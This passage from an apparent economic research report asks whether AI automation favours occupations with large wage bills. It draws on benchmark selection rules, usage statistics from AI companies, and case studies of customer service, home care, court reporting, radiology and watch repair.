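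AI developers also know programming better than they know law or management, so they can write realistic programming tasks and recognize bad answers without hiring anyone. This may also be why academic researchers favored computer science even more than start-ups did.

Finally, a laboratory can use a better programming model in its own research. Like the bakery that builds its own vision system, it then keeps the whole saving. Faster progress in AI could also be worth far more to the laboratory than the wages it saves, so programmers' wage bill would understate the value of automating their work. Apart from a set of exam questions, the earlier benchmarks that OpenAI listed as leading up to GDPval all tested software engineering or AI research. One of them, SWE-Lancer, uses more than 1,400 freelance programming jobs worth $1 million in total (OpenAI, *Introducing the SWE-Lancer benchmark*,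 2025). OpenAI was therefore already valuing tasks by what people were paid for them before GDPval, but only within software.

Programming skill may also help with other work, to the extent that skills carry over from one task to another. Wang and colleagues note that people use software in many fields, and the newsletter article *Toward agent benchmarks that reflect human work* calls software engineering "an incubator" for other uses of AI agents.

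The evidence doesn't show how much each explanation contributes. Ease of checking has the most direct support, because benchmark makers often say they excluded work that was hard to evaluate. Laboratories plausibly favor programming to speed up their own research, but the main evidence for this is their incentives. A list of benchmarks can't confirm it, especially since academics made many of them.

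Rubrics may reduce software's advantage. For JobBench, Li and colleagues found that a cheap AI judge using expert-written rubrics gave nearly the same scores as a more expensive one. The cheap judge could grade a full run of the test for about $2. But writing a rubric is a fixed cost, so market size could matter more to laboratories' choices as they move from programming to work that needs rubrics.

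### What a selection rule says about spending

OpenAI's rule for GDPval shows that the company wanted to know how its models perform in large, digital occupations, but it doesn't prove that OpenAI hoped to earn money from them. Someone with no interest in revenue who wanted to measure AI's effect on the economy would also start with the occupations that earn the most. Patwardhan and colleagues say their purpose is to assess AI's economic relevance before people adopt it widely.

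GDPval also can't show how OpenAI divides its training budget. Every occupation in the test has 30 tasks, so software developers have 30 of the 1,320, or 2.3 percent, which matches their share of US pay only by coincidence. OpenAI could spend half its training budget on programming and still publish a test with these proportions.

The choice of test can still affect which training data laboratories buy. A laboratory that wants a high GDPval score has a reason to train on similar work. Snorkel AI's *GDPval* page advertises a dataset called GDPval+, which extends OpenAI's idea to harder and more interactive tasks. If laboratories buy such data mainly for the same 44 occupations, the rule used to select occupations for the test will also direct training toward occupations with large wage bills.

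Some suppliers are already going beyond the 44 occupations in GDPval. Snorkel AI also wrote 83 tasks for *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), a study of how much economic value AI produces per unit of energy. These tasks add 36 occupations, including bioinformatics scientists and environmental scientists, and aren't weighted by contribution to GDP. That is only about two tasks per occupation, too few to train a model or test it thoroughly.

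Laboratories may also use wage bills to choose the software on which agents practice. *Gym-Anything* (2026) offers a method for this that covers 894 occupations. It estimates the GDP that each occupation accounts for as

wage bill × (total US compensation / total US wages) × (US GDP / total US compensation)

Total compensation cancels out, leaving each occupation's wage bill multiplied by the ratio of GDP to total wages. That ratio is the same for every occupation, so the ranking is the same as a ranking by wage bill. The method then uses GPT-5 to list the kinds of software each occupation uses. A small occupation could benefit if it uses the same programs as a large one. For example, an agent that practices with accounting software to do accountants' work might also learn to do a watch repairer's invoices.

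Laboratories' spending on training tasks, broken down by occupation, would be the best evidence of their priorities, but outsiders can't easily get it. Katya's managers called the company that would use her work only "the client", so even the people writing the tasks may not know which laboratory is paying. Job advertisements from companies such as Mercor are a possible substitute, because they have to state the expertise required. Researchers could count the advertised hours for each occupation and compare them with its wage bill, though the advertisements would miss tasks that laboratories write themselves or generate with AI.

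## Who uses AI at work, by size of occupation

Workers can use a general model before anyone builds a product for their trade, so what start-ups and laboratories choose to work on doesn't show whether small occupations use less AI. AI companies can investigate this by counting the tasks people give their systems. But a simple count will nearly always make large occupations look like the heaviest users, because more people work in them.

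### Counting use per worker

If every customer service representative and correspondence clerk in the United States had two conversations a week with an AI system about work, the 2,595,750 representatives would have about 5.2 million conversations a week and the 4,290 clerks about 8,600. The representatives' total would be 605 times as large, although each worker would use AI equally often. If each clerk used AI ten times as often as each representative, the clerks' total would still be about a sixtieth of the representatives'.

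Dividing by employment removes this effect:

relative use per worker = share of all AI use / share of all employment

A result of 1 means average AI use. If larger markets led to more AI use, the result would tend to rise with an occupation's wage bill.

Adjusting for population also changes which country ranks first. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) found that the United States had the largest share of conversations with Anthropic's Claude, at 21.6 percent. After the adjustment, Israel ranked first, with seven times the use expected from its working-age population.

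Another measure is the share of an occupation's tasks in which AI appears. This share still depends on headcount if the company ignores tasks that come up rarely. Suppose the company samples one in every 500 conversations from the example above. It would get about 10,400 from the representatives and 17 from the clerks. Spread evenly over 19 tasks, that is about 550 conversations per task for the representatives and fewer than one for the clerks. If the company counted only tasks with at least 15 conversations, AI would appear in all of the representatives' tasks and none of the clerks'.

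### Programmers, managers and Claude

In the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports, Anthropic uses its own models to match Claude conversations to O\*NET tasks. The first report, *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025), analyzed more than four million conversations. Software development and writing together made up nearly half of all use.

In the newest edition, from June 2026, Anthropic (2026) puts computer and mathematical work at roughly 30 percent of Claude use, compared with 4 percent of US employment, so use per worker is about 7.5 times the average. Management tasks account for 4 percent of sessions, and management occupations make up 7 percent of employment, so use per worker is about 0.6 times the average.

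If market size determined AI use, managers would use AI much more than they do, since general and operations managers have the largest wage bill of any occupation in the earlier table. Programming has other advantages, including that code is easy to check, which is one reason AI laboratories favor it.

However, these figures measure kinds of work, not who does it. Anthropic also surveyed its users and linked about 9,700 responses to records of what those users did with Claude. Managers were 23 percent of the respondents, more than three times their share of US employment. Anthropic's explanation is that managers use Claude for tasks other than management. If a manager asks Claude to write a spreadsheet formula, for example, the conversation may count as computing work.

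The survey isn't a representative sample of workers. It includes only people who use Claude fairly often, and just 12 percent of respondents were women. Both the survey and the usage records cover many countries, so comparing them with US employment gives only a rough estimate of use per worker.

Use has become less concentrated. In the March 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) reported that the ten most common tasks on Claude.ai, its chat product, fell from 24 percent of conversations in November 2025 to 19 percent in February 2026. The average wage attached to the tasks fell from $49.30 an hour to $47.90. But these changes are weak evidence that AI is spreading to new occupations, because personal use rose from 35 to 42 percent of conversations and some programming moved from Claude.ai to other products. Anthropic attributes the lower average wage mostly to that shift and to simple questions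 about topics like sports and the weather.

### How many occupations have recorded use

Anthropic estimates that about 49 percent of jobs have had at least a quarter of their tasks done with Claude. *Agentic AI in the Software Development Lifecycle* (Bhati, 2026) gives 36 percent for January 2025. The 49 percent estimate is cumulative, so a task that appeared in an earlier sample still counts even if nobody uses Claude for it now. The estimate barely changed between the last two samples.

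This measure gives every occupation equal weight, whatever its size, so it is more useful here than a share of total use. But it doesn't show which occupations are above the threshold. Niche occupations are about a quarter of all occupations, so all of them could be among the 51 percent below it.

Google's data allow a more direct comparison with employment. In the ATLAS study, Iscenko, Strand and colleagues (2026) matched about 15 million interactions with Google's AI products to more than 800 occupations. Strand told Axios that people used Gemini, Google's AI model, in 70 percent of occupations, and that these occupations accounted for 90 percent of US employment (Axios' *Google* (2026)).

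The other 30 percent of occupations therefore have 10 percent of employment. On average, an occupation with recorded AI use has almost four times as many workers as one without it, roughly 240,000 compared with 62,000 in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' figures.

This is the clearest sign in the usage data that AI reaches large occupations first, but Google's counting method could produce at least part of the pattern. Google applies a usage threshold to tasks, according to the technology news site TechInformed. If the threshold is the same for every task, small occupations will cross it less often even when their workers use AI just as much, as in the example of the clerks.

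Size also can't explain every occupation without recorded AI use. The roughly 200 niche occupations account for less than 2 percent of US wages, and probably a similar share of employment. Even if none of them had any recorded use, the 50 or so other occupations without it would need to average about 250,000 workers each to bring the total to 10 percent of employment. Most workers in occupations without recorded use must therefore be in fairly large ones, which perhaps have no recorded use because the work is physical.

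Even people who use Gemini use it for a limited part of their job. Strand put the share at 21 percent of tasks for the average worker. TechInformed reports that only 3 percent of occupations had Gemini activity in more than three-quarters of their tasks. These occupations include software testers, human resources specialists and document management specialists.

### What Copilot users do, and which occupations do the same

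Workers in a small occupation may have too few AI conversations to study. Researchers can partly avoid this problem by studying activities that many occupations share, such as answering customers' questions. Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) did this in *Working with AI*, using 200,000 US conversations with Microsoft's free chatbot, Bing Copilot, from January to September 2024. All the researchers worked at Microsoft at the time.

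They used GPT-4o to match each conversation to any of 332 work activities. An activity counted as covered if it made up at least 0.05 percent of use. They then gave each occupation an "AI applicability score", which is the sum over its covered activities of

completion rate × scope × importance

The completion rate is the share of conversations in which Copilot finished the user's task. Scope is the share in which Copilot showed it could help with at least a moderate part of the activity. Importance is how much the activity matters to the occupation. If an activity has a completion rate of 0.86, a scope of 0.5 and an importance of 0.2, it adds their product, 0.086, to the score. Tomlinson and colleagues calculated one version of the score from what users were trying to do and another from what Copilot did, and averaged the two.

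This calculation doesn't use an occupation's headcount. If millions of people use Copilot to write letters, correspondence clerks get a high score even if no clerk has ever used it. The score therefore avoids the problem of counting small occupations, but it doesn't measure whether their workers use AI. It is closer to a measure of exposure based on what AI has done for other people.

Tomlinson and colleagues list scores for 94 groups of occupations and roughly how many people work in each. The table averages those scores by size.

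| Workers in the group | Number of groups | Average score | Highest score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 2 million | 26 | 0.18 | Sales representatives, services (0.35) | Home health aides and nursing assistants (0.04) |
| 500,000 to 2 million | 30 | 0.17 | Media and communication workers (0.38) | Grounds maintenance workers (0.04) |
| Less than 500,000 | 38 | 0.15 | Mathematical science occupations; tour and travel guides (both 0.32) | Forest and conservation workers (0.03) |

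The averages differ by only 0.03, while scores within each row differ by about 0.3 or more. A group's size is therefore a poor predictor of how much of its work resembles what people do with Copilot. But these groups are much larger than individual occupations, and one with 400,000 workers could contain several niche occupations very different from the rest.

Pay was also only weakly correlated with the scores (0.13), accounting for less than 2 percent of their variation. Earlier studies found a much stronger link between pay and predicted AI exposure. Tomlinson and colleagues suggest that the difference is partly because they gave more weight to occupations with more workers, which some earlier researchers didn't do. Their result therefore describes the typical worker better than the typical occupation, and niche occupations have almost no influence on it.

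Smaller occupations were also more likely to be missing. Tomlinson and colleagues dropped 74 occupations because O\*NET had no task data for them. These averaged about 28,000 workers each, compared with about 190,000 for those that remained.

People's uses of Copilot became more varied over the nine months. It took 20 kinds of user goal to make up three-quarters of activity in the first month and 28 in the last. But these data are more than two years old and predate the wide use of AI agents.

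### Employment in the highest- and lowest-scoring occupations

*Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, combines the Copilot scores with data on employment and pay from 2019 to 2024. It uses only the occupations at the two ends of the ranking.

| | Highest scores | Lowest scores |
|---|---|---|
| Occupations | 38 | 35 |
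| Workers in 2024 | 8.62 million | 3.91 million |
| Average workers per occupation | 227,000 | 112,000 |
| Average annual pay in 2024 | $77,138 | $70,363 |
| Change in employment since 2019 | +4.1% | −1.3% |

The high-scoring occupations are, on average, about twice as large as the low-scoring ones. However, customer service representatives make up around 30 percent of the workers in the high-scoring group, and without them the group's average falls to about 163,000 workers per occupation. Comparing only the extremes also leaves out roughly nine-tenths of the occupations that Tomlinson and colleagues scored.

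Individual scores fit the theory of technological opportunity better. Historians are a tiny occupation and customer service representatives a huge one, but both score high, at 0.48 and 0.44. Dredge operators and dishwashers both score 0.02 or less, although there are far more dishwashers. Historians and customer service representatives spend much of their time handling information, while dredge operators and dishwashers do physical work.

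Broady and colleagues found that employment grew in the high-scoring occupations, so a high score didn't mean immediate job losses. But the figures can't show how AI affected employment in either high- or low-scoring occupations, because most of the period came before generative AI was widely used at work and the pandemic reduced employment in both groups.

Pay is also hard to compare, because the low-scoring group includes oral surgeons and prosthodontists (dentists who specialize in replacement teeth) as well as roofers and dishwashers. If the average gives every occupation equal weight, a few very well-paid ones could raise it considerably.

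### Exposure and the number of workers

If AI were best suited to large occupations, greater use in them would be hard to attribute to market size. Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, found no clear relationship between exposure and the number of people employed in an occupation, though exposure may be slightly higher in more common ones. Exposure mostly rose with pay.

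These are exposure scores and contain no information about use. Schaal had three AI models rate about 19,000 O\*NET tasks on four characteristics:

- how much people differ in their ability to do the task
- how much of the necessary knowledge is hard to put into words
- how much digital data exists for training
- how far the human brain still has an advantage over current AI methods

Schaal then averaged the ratings for each occupation, counting core tasks twice. Management, science and engineering scored high, while maintenance, agriculture and construction scored low. An earlier index by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues showed the same pattern for employment and pay.

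Only pay is clearly linked to exposure in these results, so comparing occupations with similar pay but very different headcounts would test market size better than comparing wage bills.

Schaal's results don't include every small occupation. The comparison with other indexes covers 681 occupations, partly because one of the AI models returned usable ratings only about 60 percent of the time.

### Chat, business software and the cost of use

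People use Claude mainly in a chat window or through an API, which lets a company's own software send requests to the model. A watch repairer can start chatting within minutes, but somebody has to write and test a program before a company can use the API. If the fixed cost of adapting AI keeps it out of small occupations, API use should cover a narrower range of work than chat does.

API use covers a narrower range of tasks than Claude.ai use. In February 2026, the ten most common tasks made up 33 percent of API use, up from 28 percent in August 2025, and 19 percent of Claude.ai use, according to Anthropic. Computing work accounted for nearly half of API use and 35 percent of chat use, according to Bhati. The real gap in range may be larger, because Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, divides a job into many small requests that Anthropic's system labels as different tasks.

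Much of that concentration comes from programming, so market size doesn't necessarily explain it. But customer service tasks are also common in the API data. Between November 2025 and February 2026, the shares of sales outreach (such as finding potential customers and drafting emails to them) and automated trading each at least doubled. Customer service and sales both employ millions of people, which fits the market-size argument.

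Companies also delegate more. Appel and colleagues found that 77 percent of API use in August 2025 was automated, meaning that Claude did the task with little human involvement, compared with about 50 percent on Claude.ai. Automated use of the API had fallen sharply by February 2026, so the gap may now be smaller. In the June edition, Anthropic still found more delegation in Claude Code than in its chat products. A typical chat that produced a blog post or article took 13 exchanges, while a typical Claude Code session for the same purpose took one human prompt.

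The cost per use doesn't seem to deter companies much. Appel and colleagues found that the most common API tasks tended to cost more than less common ones, and that companies were only weakly sensitive to price. They suggest that what Claude can do, and how much a company gains from automating a task, matter more.

That finding concerns running costs, but the market-size argument depends on fixed costs. Suppose a company would have to spend $100,000 organizing its records before Claude could do a particular job, and would then run the job 10,000 times a year at 10 cents each. Halving the price of each run would save $500 a year, which would hardly affect whether the company went ahead. Appel and colleagues think that organizing data and gathering the context a model needs may be a bottleneck for some companies. If so, AI could be cheap to run in a small occupation and still not be worth setting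 up.

The API data also include only companies that have already paid those setup costs, not companies that decided they were too high. Weak price sensitivity among current users is therefore little evidence of why other companies don't use the API.

Later editions suggest that users spend more on higher-value work. Use of Opus, Anthropic's most expensive class of model in that study, rises by 1.5 percentage points on Claude.ai and 2.8 points on the API for each additional $10 an hour in a task's typical wage. Marketing managers earn roughly twice as much as editors, and conversations about their work use about 2.5 times as much text.

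There are large exceptions. Pharmacists earn almost three times as much as statistical assistants, but conversations about their work use about a twentieth as much text. The cost of running a task depends on the task and the pay, not on how many people do it.

### Matching conversations to workers and products

Nearly all of these results depend on an AI model to classify conversations by the work they belong to. Tomlinson and colleagues checked their system against human judgments of 195 conversations, about half of which they kept for the final test. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the AI system agreed with people at about 0.40. People agreed with each other at only about 0.51, so many conversations have no single right answer.

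This uncertainty is worse for small occupations that share tasks with large ones. If a correspondence clerk asks Claude to draft a reply to a complaint, the system may count the conversation as customer service. Because there are 605 times as many customer service representatives as correspondence clerks, wrongly assigning even one in a hundred of the representatives' conversations to clerks could make clerks look like very heavy users.

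To comply with privacy rules, Anthropic grouped occupations that had few respondents with others of similar exposure when it compared its survey with other measures of exposure. As a result, readers cannot see whether the smallest occupations differ from the rest.

OpenAI's data don't fill these gaps, although ChatGPT had reached 10 percent of the world's population by July 2025, according to a study by Aaron Chatterji and others that Broady and colleagues cite. That study found more writing than Microsoft found in its Copilot data. Both it and a 2026 study of how organizations use ChatGPT classify work activities, but Tomlinson and colleagues point out that neither uses its classification to measure how relevant AI is to each occupation. The two studies therefore don't provide a comparable ranking by employment or pay.

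The US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey asks companies whether they use AI, but it groups the answers by sector and number of employees, not by occupation. Small firms have trouble covering fixed costs, so low use among them would be weak evidence about small occupations. The survey also counts a large hospital as a user if it schedules appointments with AI, even if its few medical illustrators have never tried it.

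Surveys of workers come closer to measuring who uses AI at work, since people can use AI that their employer hasn't bought. Appel and colleagues cite a Gallup poll in which 40 percent of US employees said they used AI at work in 2025, up from 20 percent in 2023. But a national figure could double even if AI use in the smallest occupations didn't change.

Records of use also can't show whether a company has built a product for an occupation. A court reporter might correct a transcript by pasting it into Claude, or by using a company's transcript-correction software, which runs on Claude through the API. Anthropic may see very similar requests in both cases, but only the second involves a product made for the task. A researcher would have to look for the products themselves to tell the two cases apart.

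## Five occupations that separate size from other causes

Many small occupations are also manual, so either their size or the manual work could explain why AI does very little of the work of paperhangers, musical instrument repairers and watch repairers. AI hasn't taken over the work of janitors or restaurant cooks either, even though those occupations have wage bills of $86 billion and $55 billion. Some small occupations work almost entirely with text. Proofreaders earn about $250 million a year in total, and any general language model can correct a page of prose.

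Separating the effect of size from that of physical work requires occupations that are large and physical, or small and digital. The table includes one of each and three others. Headcount and pay are Bureau of Labor Statistics figures for May 2025.

| Occupation | Workers | Mean pay | Wage bill | Size theory predicts | Dedicated AI products | The work by 2026 | Fits best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
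| Customer service representatives | 2,595,750 | $46,590 | $121 billion | Early | Many | AI answers many routine questions | Size and opportunity |
| Home health and personal care aides | 4,305,810 | $36,120 | $156 billion | First of the five | Some, for company and office work | People do the physical care | Opportunity, perhaps stakes |
| Court reporters | 12,870 | $78,760 | $1.01 billion | Late | Several | Recording and AI transcription are spreading | Opportunity, then rules |
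| Radiologists | 26,770 | $381,530 | $10.2 billion | Fairly early | Hundreds | AI assists, and hiring is strong | Opportunity, then rules |
| Watch and clock repairers | 1,310 | $70,840 | $93 million | Last or never | None well known | People do the repairs | Size or opportunity |

Home care aides and court reporters are the most useful pair. The aides' wage bill is about 150 times as large, so if automation followed market size, developers would have automated their work first. Instead, they automated court reporting first. Customer service has about 120 times the wage bill of court reporting, yet both have dedicated products. Home care has about 1,700 times the wage bill of watch repair, yet people still do the hands-on work in both.

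### Customer service representatives

Size and technological opportunity both predict early automation in customer service. Companies have records of past conversations that they can use to train and test a system. Salesforce, Zendesk and Intercom sell AI agents that answer customers directly, and start-ups such as Sierra and Decagon specialize in them.

Some employers have reported large effects. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said in February 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. In 2025, its chief executive said that focusing too much on cost had lowered quality, and the company began recruiting people for customer service again. Salesforce's chief executive said that year that AI had helped the company cut its support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000. Salesforce sells the software it credits, so it has a reason to emphasize the savings.

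The occupation still has 2.6 million workers. In its projections for 2024 to 2034, the Bureau expected employment to fall by about 5 percent.

### Home health and personal care aides

Aides help older and disabled people wash, dress, eat and move around. If developers chose what to automate by an occupation's total wages, this job would be one of the first they automated.

Existing AI products mostly do other parts of the job. Home care agencies use software to schedule visits and keep records. ElliQ, a tabletop device from Intuition Robotics, chats with older people and reminds them to take their medicine, but it can't do physical tasks such as helping someone out of a bath. New York State has given it to hundreds of residents since 2022.

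Obstacles other than physical difficulty could also explain this. A machine has to cost less than an aide, and aides earn only about half the average US wage. A machine that dropped a frail person could kill them. Medicaid, the US health program for people with low incomes, funds much of this care and usually pays for the time a person spends giving it, so an agency that replaced an aide with a machine might lose the payment. One occupation can't show which of these obstacles matters most, but this one does show that an enormous wage bill isn't enough to get work automated. The Bureau expected employment of aides to grow by about 17 percent between 2024 and 2034.

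### Court reporters

Court reporters make word-for-word records of trials and of depositions, which are sworn interviews held before a trial. Many use a stenography machine, a keyboard on which they press several keys at once.

Despite the small market, several companies sell AI transcription for this work. For The Record makes software that drafts a transcript and links the words to the audio and video, according to ABA Journal. Verbit also provides courtroom transcription. Larger companies had already developed speech recognition for dictation, captions and voice assistants, so neither company had to start from nothing. Their costs specific to this occupation include better microphones and software that fits the way courts keep records.

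The wage bill understates this market. *The Job That AI Was Supposed to Kill Needs More Humans* (Pohle, 2026), a Wall Street Journal article, cites an estimate of just under 23,000 US court reporters, compared with the Bureau's 12,870. Freelancers probably account for most of the difference. Reporters also sell transcripts. California Courts' *Shortage of Court Reporters in California* reports that the state courts spent $25.2 million on transcripts in the 2024–25 fiscal year, and that a private reporter costs an average of $3,300 per day of trial. But even if the market were twice the wage bill, it would be about a sixtieth the size of customer service's.

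Legal rules help explain where courts use the technology. California law generally bars courts from making the official record by electronic recording. The exceptions are limited civil cases, which involve smaller sums, and misdemeanor and infraction cases, according to At the Lectern's *Electronic-recording case will likely be argued on the June calendar* (2026). In other cases, only a certified reporter may take down the record, but the California Senate Judiciary Committee notes that the reporter may do it by "voicewriting", which means repeating everything into a mask so that speech recognition software can turn it into text.

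Enforcing this rule became harder as reporters retired. Pohle reports that about 72 percent of the civil cases affected by the ban had no verbatim record between April 2023 and June 2025. Courts often assign their available reporters to felony cases first (KALW's *California Supreme Court rules that courts must allow electronic recordings of hearings* (2026)). On August 10, 2026, the state's Supreme Court ruled that low-income people in civil cases must get an official record, by electronic recording if no reporter is available (California Courts' *California Supreme Court orders electronic recording when court reporters unavailable* (2026)). The judges created this exception without any change in the technology or the size of the market.

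Recording a hearing doesn't automate its transcript. North Dakota phased out stenographers in 2026 and now records all proceedings. The state's court administrator told Pohle that a stenographer's transcript could cost hundreds of dollars, compared with $10 for an electronic recording. The two prices aren't directly comparable, because a recording still has to be turned into text before a lawyer can quote it easily. Government Technology reported that speech recognition could do this under the state's original proposal. North Dakota Courts' *Administrative Rule 39* makes court staff responsible for preparing the transcript, though they could presumably start from a software draft.

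The software's accuracy is disputed. In February 2026, the National Court Reporters Association said that AI can be a helpful supplement but can't create and preserve the record as well as a certified person (The JCR's *NCRA Board of Directors adopts new AI position statement* (2026)). The association has an obvious interest in this claim, but reporters do handle things that a microphone misses or garbles, such as gestures and words spoken over a slamming door. Reporters also make mistakes. To qualify in Texas, a candidate has to type 225 words a minute for five minutes with 95 percent accuracy, which allows 56 mistakes in 1,125 words. The U.S. Senate's *Research and Oversight of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Courts Act of 2026* (2026), a bill from March, would have a task force study whether speech recognition affects the accuracy of transcripts.

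The number of court reporters was falling long before AI transcription was good enough to compete with them. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2005* counted 17,130, about a third more than in 2025. Pohle attributes the shortage to retirements and a lack of newcomers, and says it has created an opening for AI. This fits the theory that a shortage of workers attracts automation. It fits the market-size argument less well, because the occupation's inflation-adjusted wage bill has shrunk by about a fifth since 2005.

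### Radiologists

Radiologists interpret X-rays and other medical scans. There are few of them, but they are paid so well that their wage bill is ten times that of court reporters. The market-size argument therefore predicts that developers would take an interest early, and they have. In *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, Alshahrani (2026) analyzed the Food and Drug Administration's list of AI devices through June 2026. The agency's radiology panel had reviewed 1,230 of the 1,614 authorizations, or 76 percent.

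Comparing radiologists with other doctors separates market size from opportunity better than comparing them with aides or clerks, because all doctors are well paid and can do serious harm. The table multiplies the Bureau's figures for each of six specialties and lists the results next to Alshahrani's counts.

| Specialty | US wage bill | AI authorizations from the matching panel |
|---|---|---|
| Anesthesiologists | $14.0 billion | 30 |
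| Radiologists | $10.2 billion | 1,230 |
| Cardiologists | $7.9 billion | 154 |
| Obstetricians and gynecologists | $5.9 billion | 5 |
| Pathologists | $3.2 billion | 10 |
| Neurologists | $2.8 billion | 73 |

Radiologists earn about three times as much in total as pathologists but have 123 times as many authorizations. Anesthesiologists earn more in total than radiologists but have a fortieth as many authorizations. Market size explains very little of these differences. Radiologists and pathologists both diagnose disease from images, but hospitals have stored scans as digital files for decades, while many pathologists still look at glass slides through a microscope. Golshani and Joseph (2026) studied an earlier version of the list in *Three Decades of Food and Drug Administration Authorizations*. They found that growth was concentrated in "image-rich diagnostic specialties", according to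 AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*.

The list exaggerates the gap in two ways. First, it includes scanners. Alshahrani found that 399 authorizations were for imaging machines with built-in AI, such as ultrasound and MRI scanners. Hospitals buy a scanner to take pictures, so radiologists' pay is a poor guide to the market for it. Without these machines, radiology would still have at least 831 authorizations. Second, the list omits a lot of software that works with text. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that programs for administrative support or patient records don't legally count as medical devices. A family doctor may therefore use AI every day to write notes without that software appearing on the list.

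An early lead can also make later products cheaper. A company with a new kind of device can ask the agency to create a category for it, and later companies then only have to show that their devices are substantially equivalent to an existing one. Alshahrani counted 40 authorizations of new kinds of AI device, and 22 of the categories they created later received a total of 181 further clearances. The first company in a field pays for some of the work its competitors would otherwise have to do, so a specialty with many devices tends to attract more.

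These products have not put radiologists out of work. In 2016, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists, because AI would be better at the job within five years, or ten at most. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*, reports 7,469 job openings in May 2026, of which 1,470 had been open for more than 60 days. Average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, up 9 percent in a year. Radiologists' caseloads grew by 25 percent between 2018 and early 2025, partly because AI has made scans cheaper and faster to produce.

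However, the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 31,960 radiologists in May 2023 and only 26,770 two years later, a drop of 16 percent. Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes the economist Christoph Herpfer as saying the number has grown by about 10 percent over ten years. The Bureau leaves out partners in unincorporated practices, so its count can fall when radiologists change how they organize their businesses. A decline caused by AI would also be hard to reconcile with rising pay and thousands of unfilled jobs.

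Rules keep radiologists involved even where software could read the scans. Medicare and Medicaid pay for a scan's interpretation only if a licensed physician does the final read, and it is unclear who would be liable if AI missed a tumor. Rules are only part of the explanation, because radiologists also advise other doctors and perform procedures. Herpfer argues that they spend more time on such tasks when AI speeds up the reading. The company Rad AI drafts the conclusions of radiologists' reports and says this saves them close to an hour per shift, but other tools may save less. Andrew Moriarity, a radiologist interviewed in Issue Number One's *AI promised productivity gains for radiologists* (2026), compares medical AI to the self-driving cars of 2010, which needed more people than ordinary cars did.

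### Watch and clock repairers

There is no well-known AI product made for watch repair, as the market-size argument predicts. But the work is also delicate and physical, so the theory of technological opportunity predicts the same thing.

Car mechanics, like watch repairers, take machines apart, find the fault and replace worn parts, but their wage bill is about $40 billion, more than 400 times as large. If a small market were the main obstacle to automating watch repair, AI should have automated much more of car repair. AI can help mechanics diagnose a fault, but people still do nearly all the repairs.

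Watch repairers do have some specialized equipment. A timing machine measures how fast or slow a watch is running from the sound of its tick, and simple ones cost less than $200. Collectors buy them too, so manufacturers don't have to recover their costs from the 1,310 repairers alone.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, November 2003* estimated that there were 3,750 watch repairers. Employment has since fallen by about 65 percent, far more than sampling error could explain. Much of the decline is probably because cheap watches aren't worth repairing and people use phones to tell the time. Average pay more than doubled over the same period, from $31,710 to $70,840, while consumer prices rose by about three-quarters. Pay may have risen because the remaining repairers are scarce or because the lower-paid ones left. The wage bill fell by only 22 percent before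 adjusting for inflation, so judging by headcount alone would overestimate how much of the market has disappeared.

### How much five cases can establish

These five occupations are enough to show that automation doesn't strictly follow market size. Developers don't always automate the largest markets first, as home care shows, or neglect small ones, as court reporting shows. But these cases don't show how strongly size matters on average. Developers could strongly favor large markets and still produce these five results, because differences in how easy the work is to automate could outweigh that preference.

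The choice of cases also favors certain answers. Court reporters and radiologists are well documented because people expected AI to replace them, and journalists went to see whether it had. Small digital occupations that no developer has considered don't get that coverage. Court reporting was also an easy small market to enter because speech recognition already existed. A harder test would be an occupation done on computers that can't be automated without technology nobody else wants. All five cases are American, and the same software might have had a larger or smaller effect on jobs in a country with different court rules or a different way of paying for scans.

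### Office work that trades share

A trade can remain manual and still use a lot of AI, because repair businesses in every trade have much the same office work. Plumbers, electricians and locksmiths all give quotes, schedule visits, answer the phone and send bills. ServiceTitan, Jobber and Housecall Pro sell software for these tasks and have added AI features, such as a receptionist that answers calls and books jobs, but the software can't do physical repairs such as replacing a leaking pipe. *AI won't replace the plumber* (Hornbeck, 2026) profiles Tim Metzner, a venture capitalist who sees AI as a way to strengthen such businesses without replacing their skilled workers.

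When occupations share a task, the relevant market for software that does it is their combined market. Locksmiths and safe repairers have a wage bill of about $830 million. Plumbers, electricians, and heating and air-conditioning mechanics together earn $114 billion. Suppose office work takes 10 percent of everyone's time and, as in the earlier invented example, a fifth of employers buy software to do it and the seller keeps a quarter of the saving for five years. The seller would earn about $21 million from locksmiths and $2.9 billion from the three larger trades. If the software cost $50 million to develop, nobody could profitably build it for locksmiths alone. But once it exists for plumbers, adapting it for locksmiths may take little more than a new price list and some different questions for callers.

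Watch repairers can benefit in the same way. A program that drafts estimates for boiler repairs can also draft them for clock repairs, and customers in both trades send similar emails asking when the work will be ready. The market for this software is all small repair businesses, so the wage bill of any one trade is a weak predictor of whether AI will be used for its office work.

This kind of automation may not affect the tradespeople's own jobs much. In a larger plumbing company, dispatchers and bookkeepers do most of the office work, so the software mainly automates work they are paid to do. In a one-person shop, the owner does the office work in the evening, so automating it leaves more time for repairs.

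### What general-purpose robots would change

A company that developed a general-purpose robot could sell the same machine to many trades, much as one language model serves many kinds of text work. The company would pay once to develop the hands, the cameras and the basic skills of moving and gripping, so automating a small occupation would require only the training, tools and safety tests specific to it. Aides, cooks and watch repairers would all lose some of the protection from automation they now get from working with their hands.

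By the end of 2025, most of the publicly known work by humanoid robots was in warehouses and factories. Agility Robotics' Digit had been carrying plastic bins in a Georgia warehouse since 2024, and Figure's robots had loaded metal parts at a BMW factory in South Carolina. In October 2025, 1X began taking orders for NEO, a household robot, with the first US deliveries planned for 2026. 1X said remote human operators would help with chores NEO couldn't yet do alone. AI improved quickly during 2026, so these examples may understate what robots can do now.

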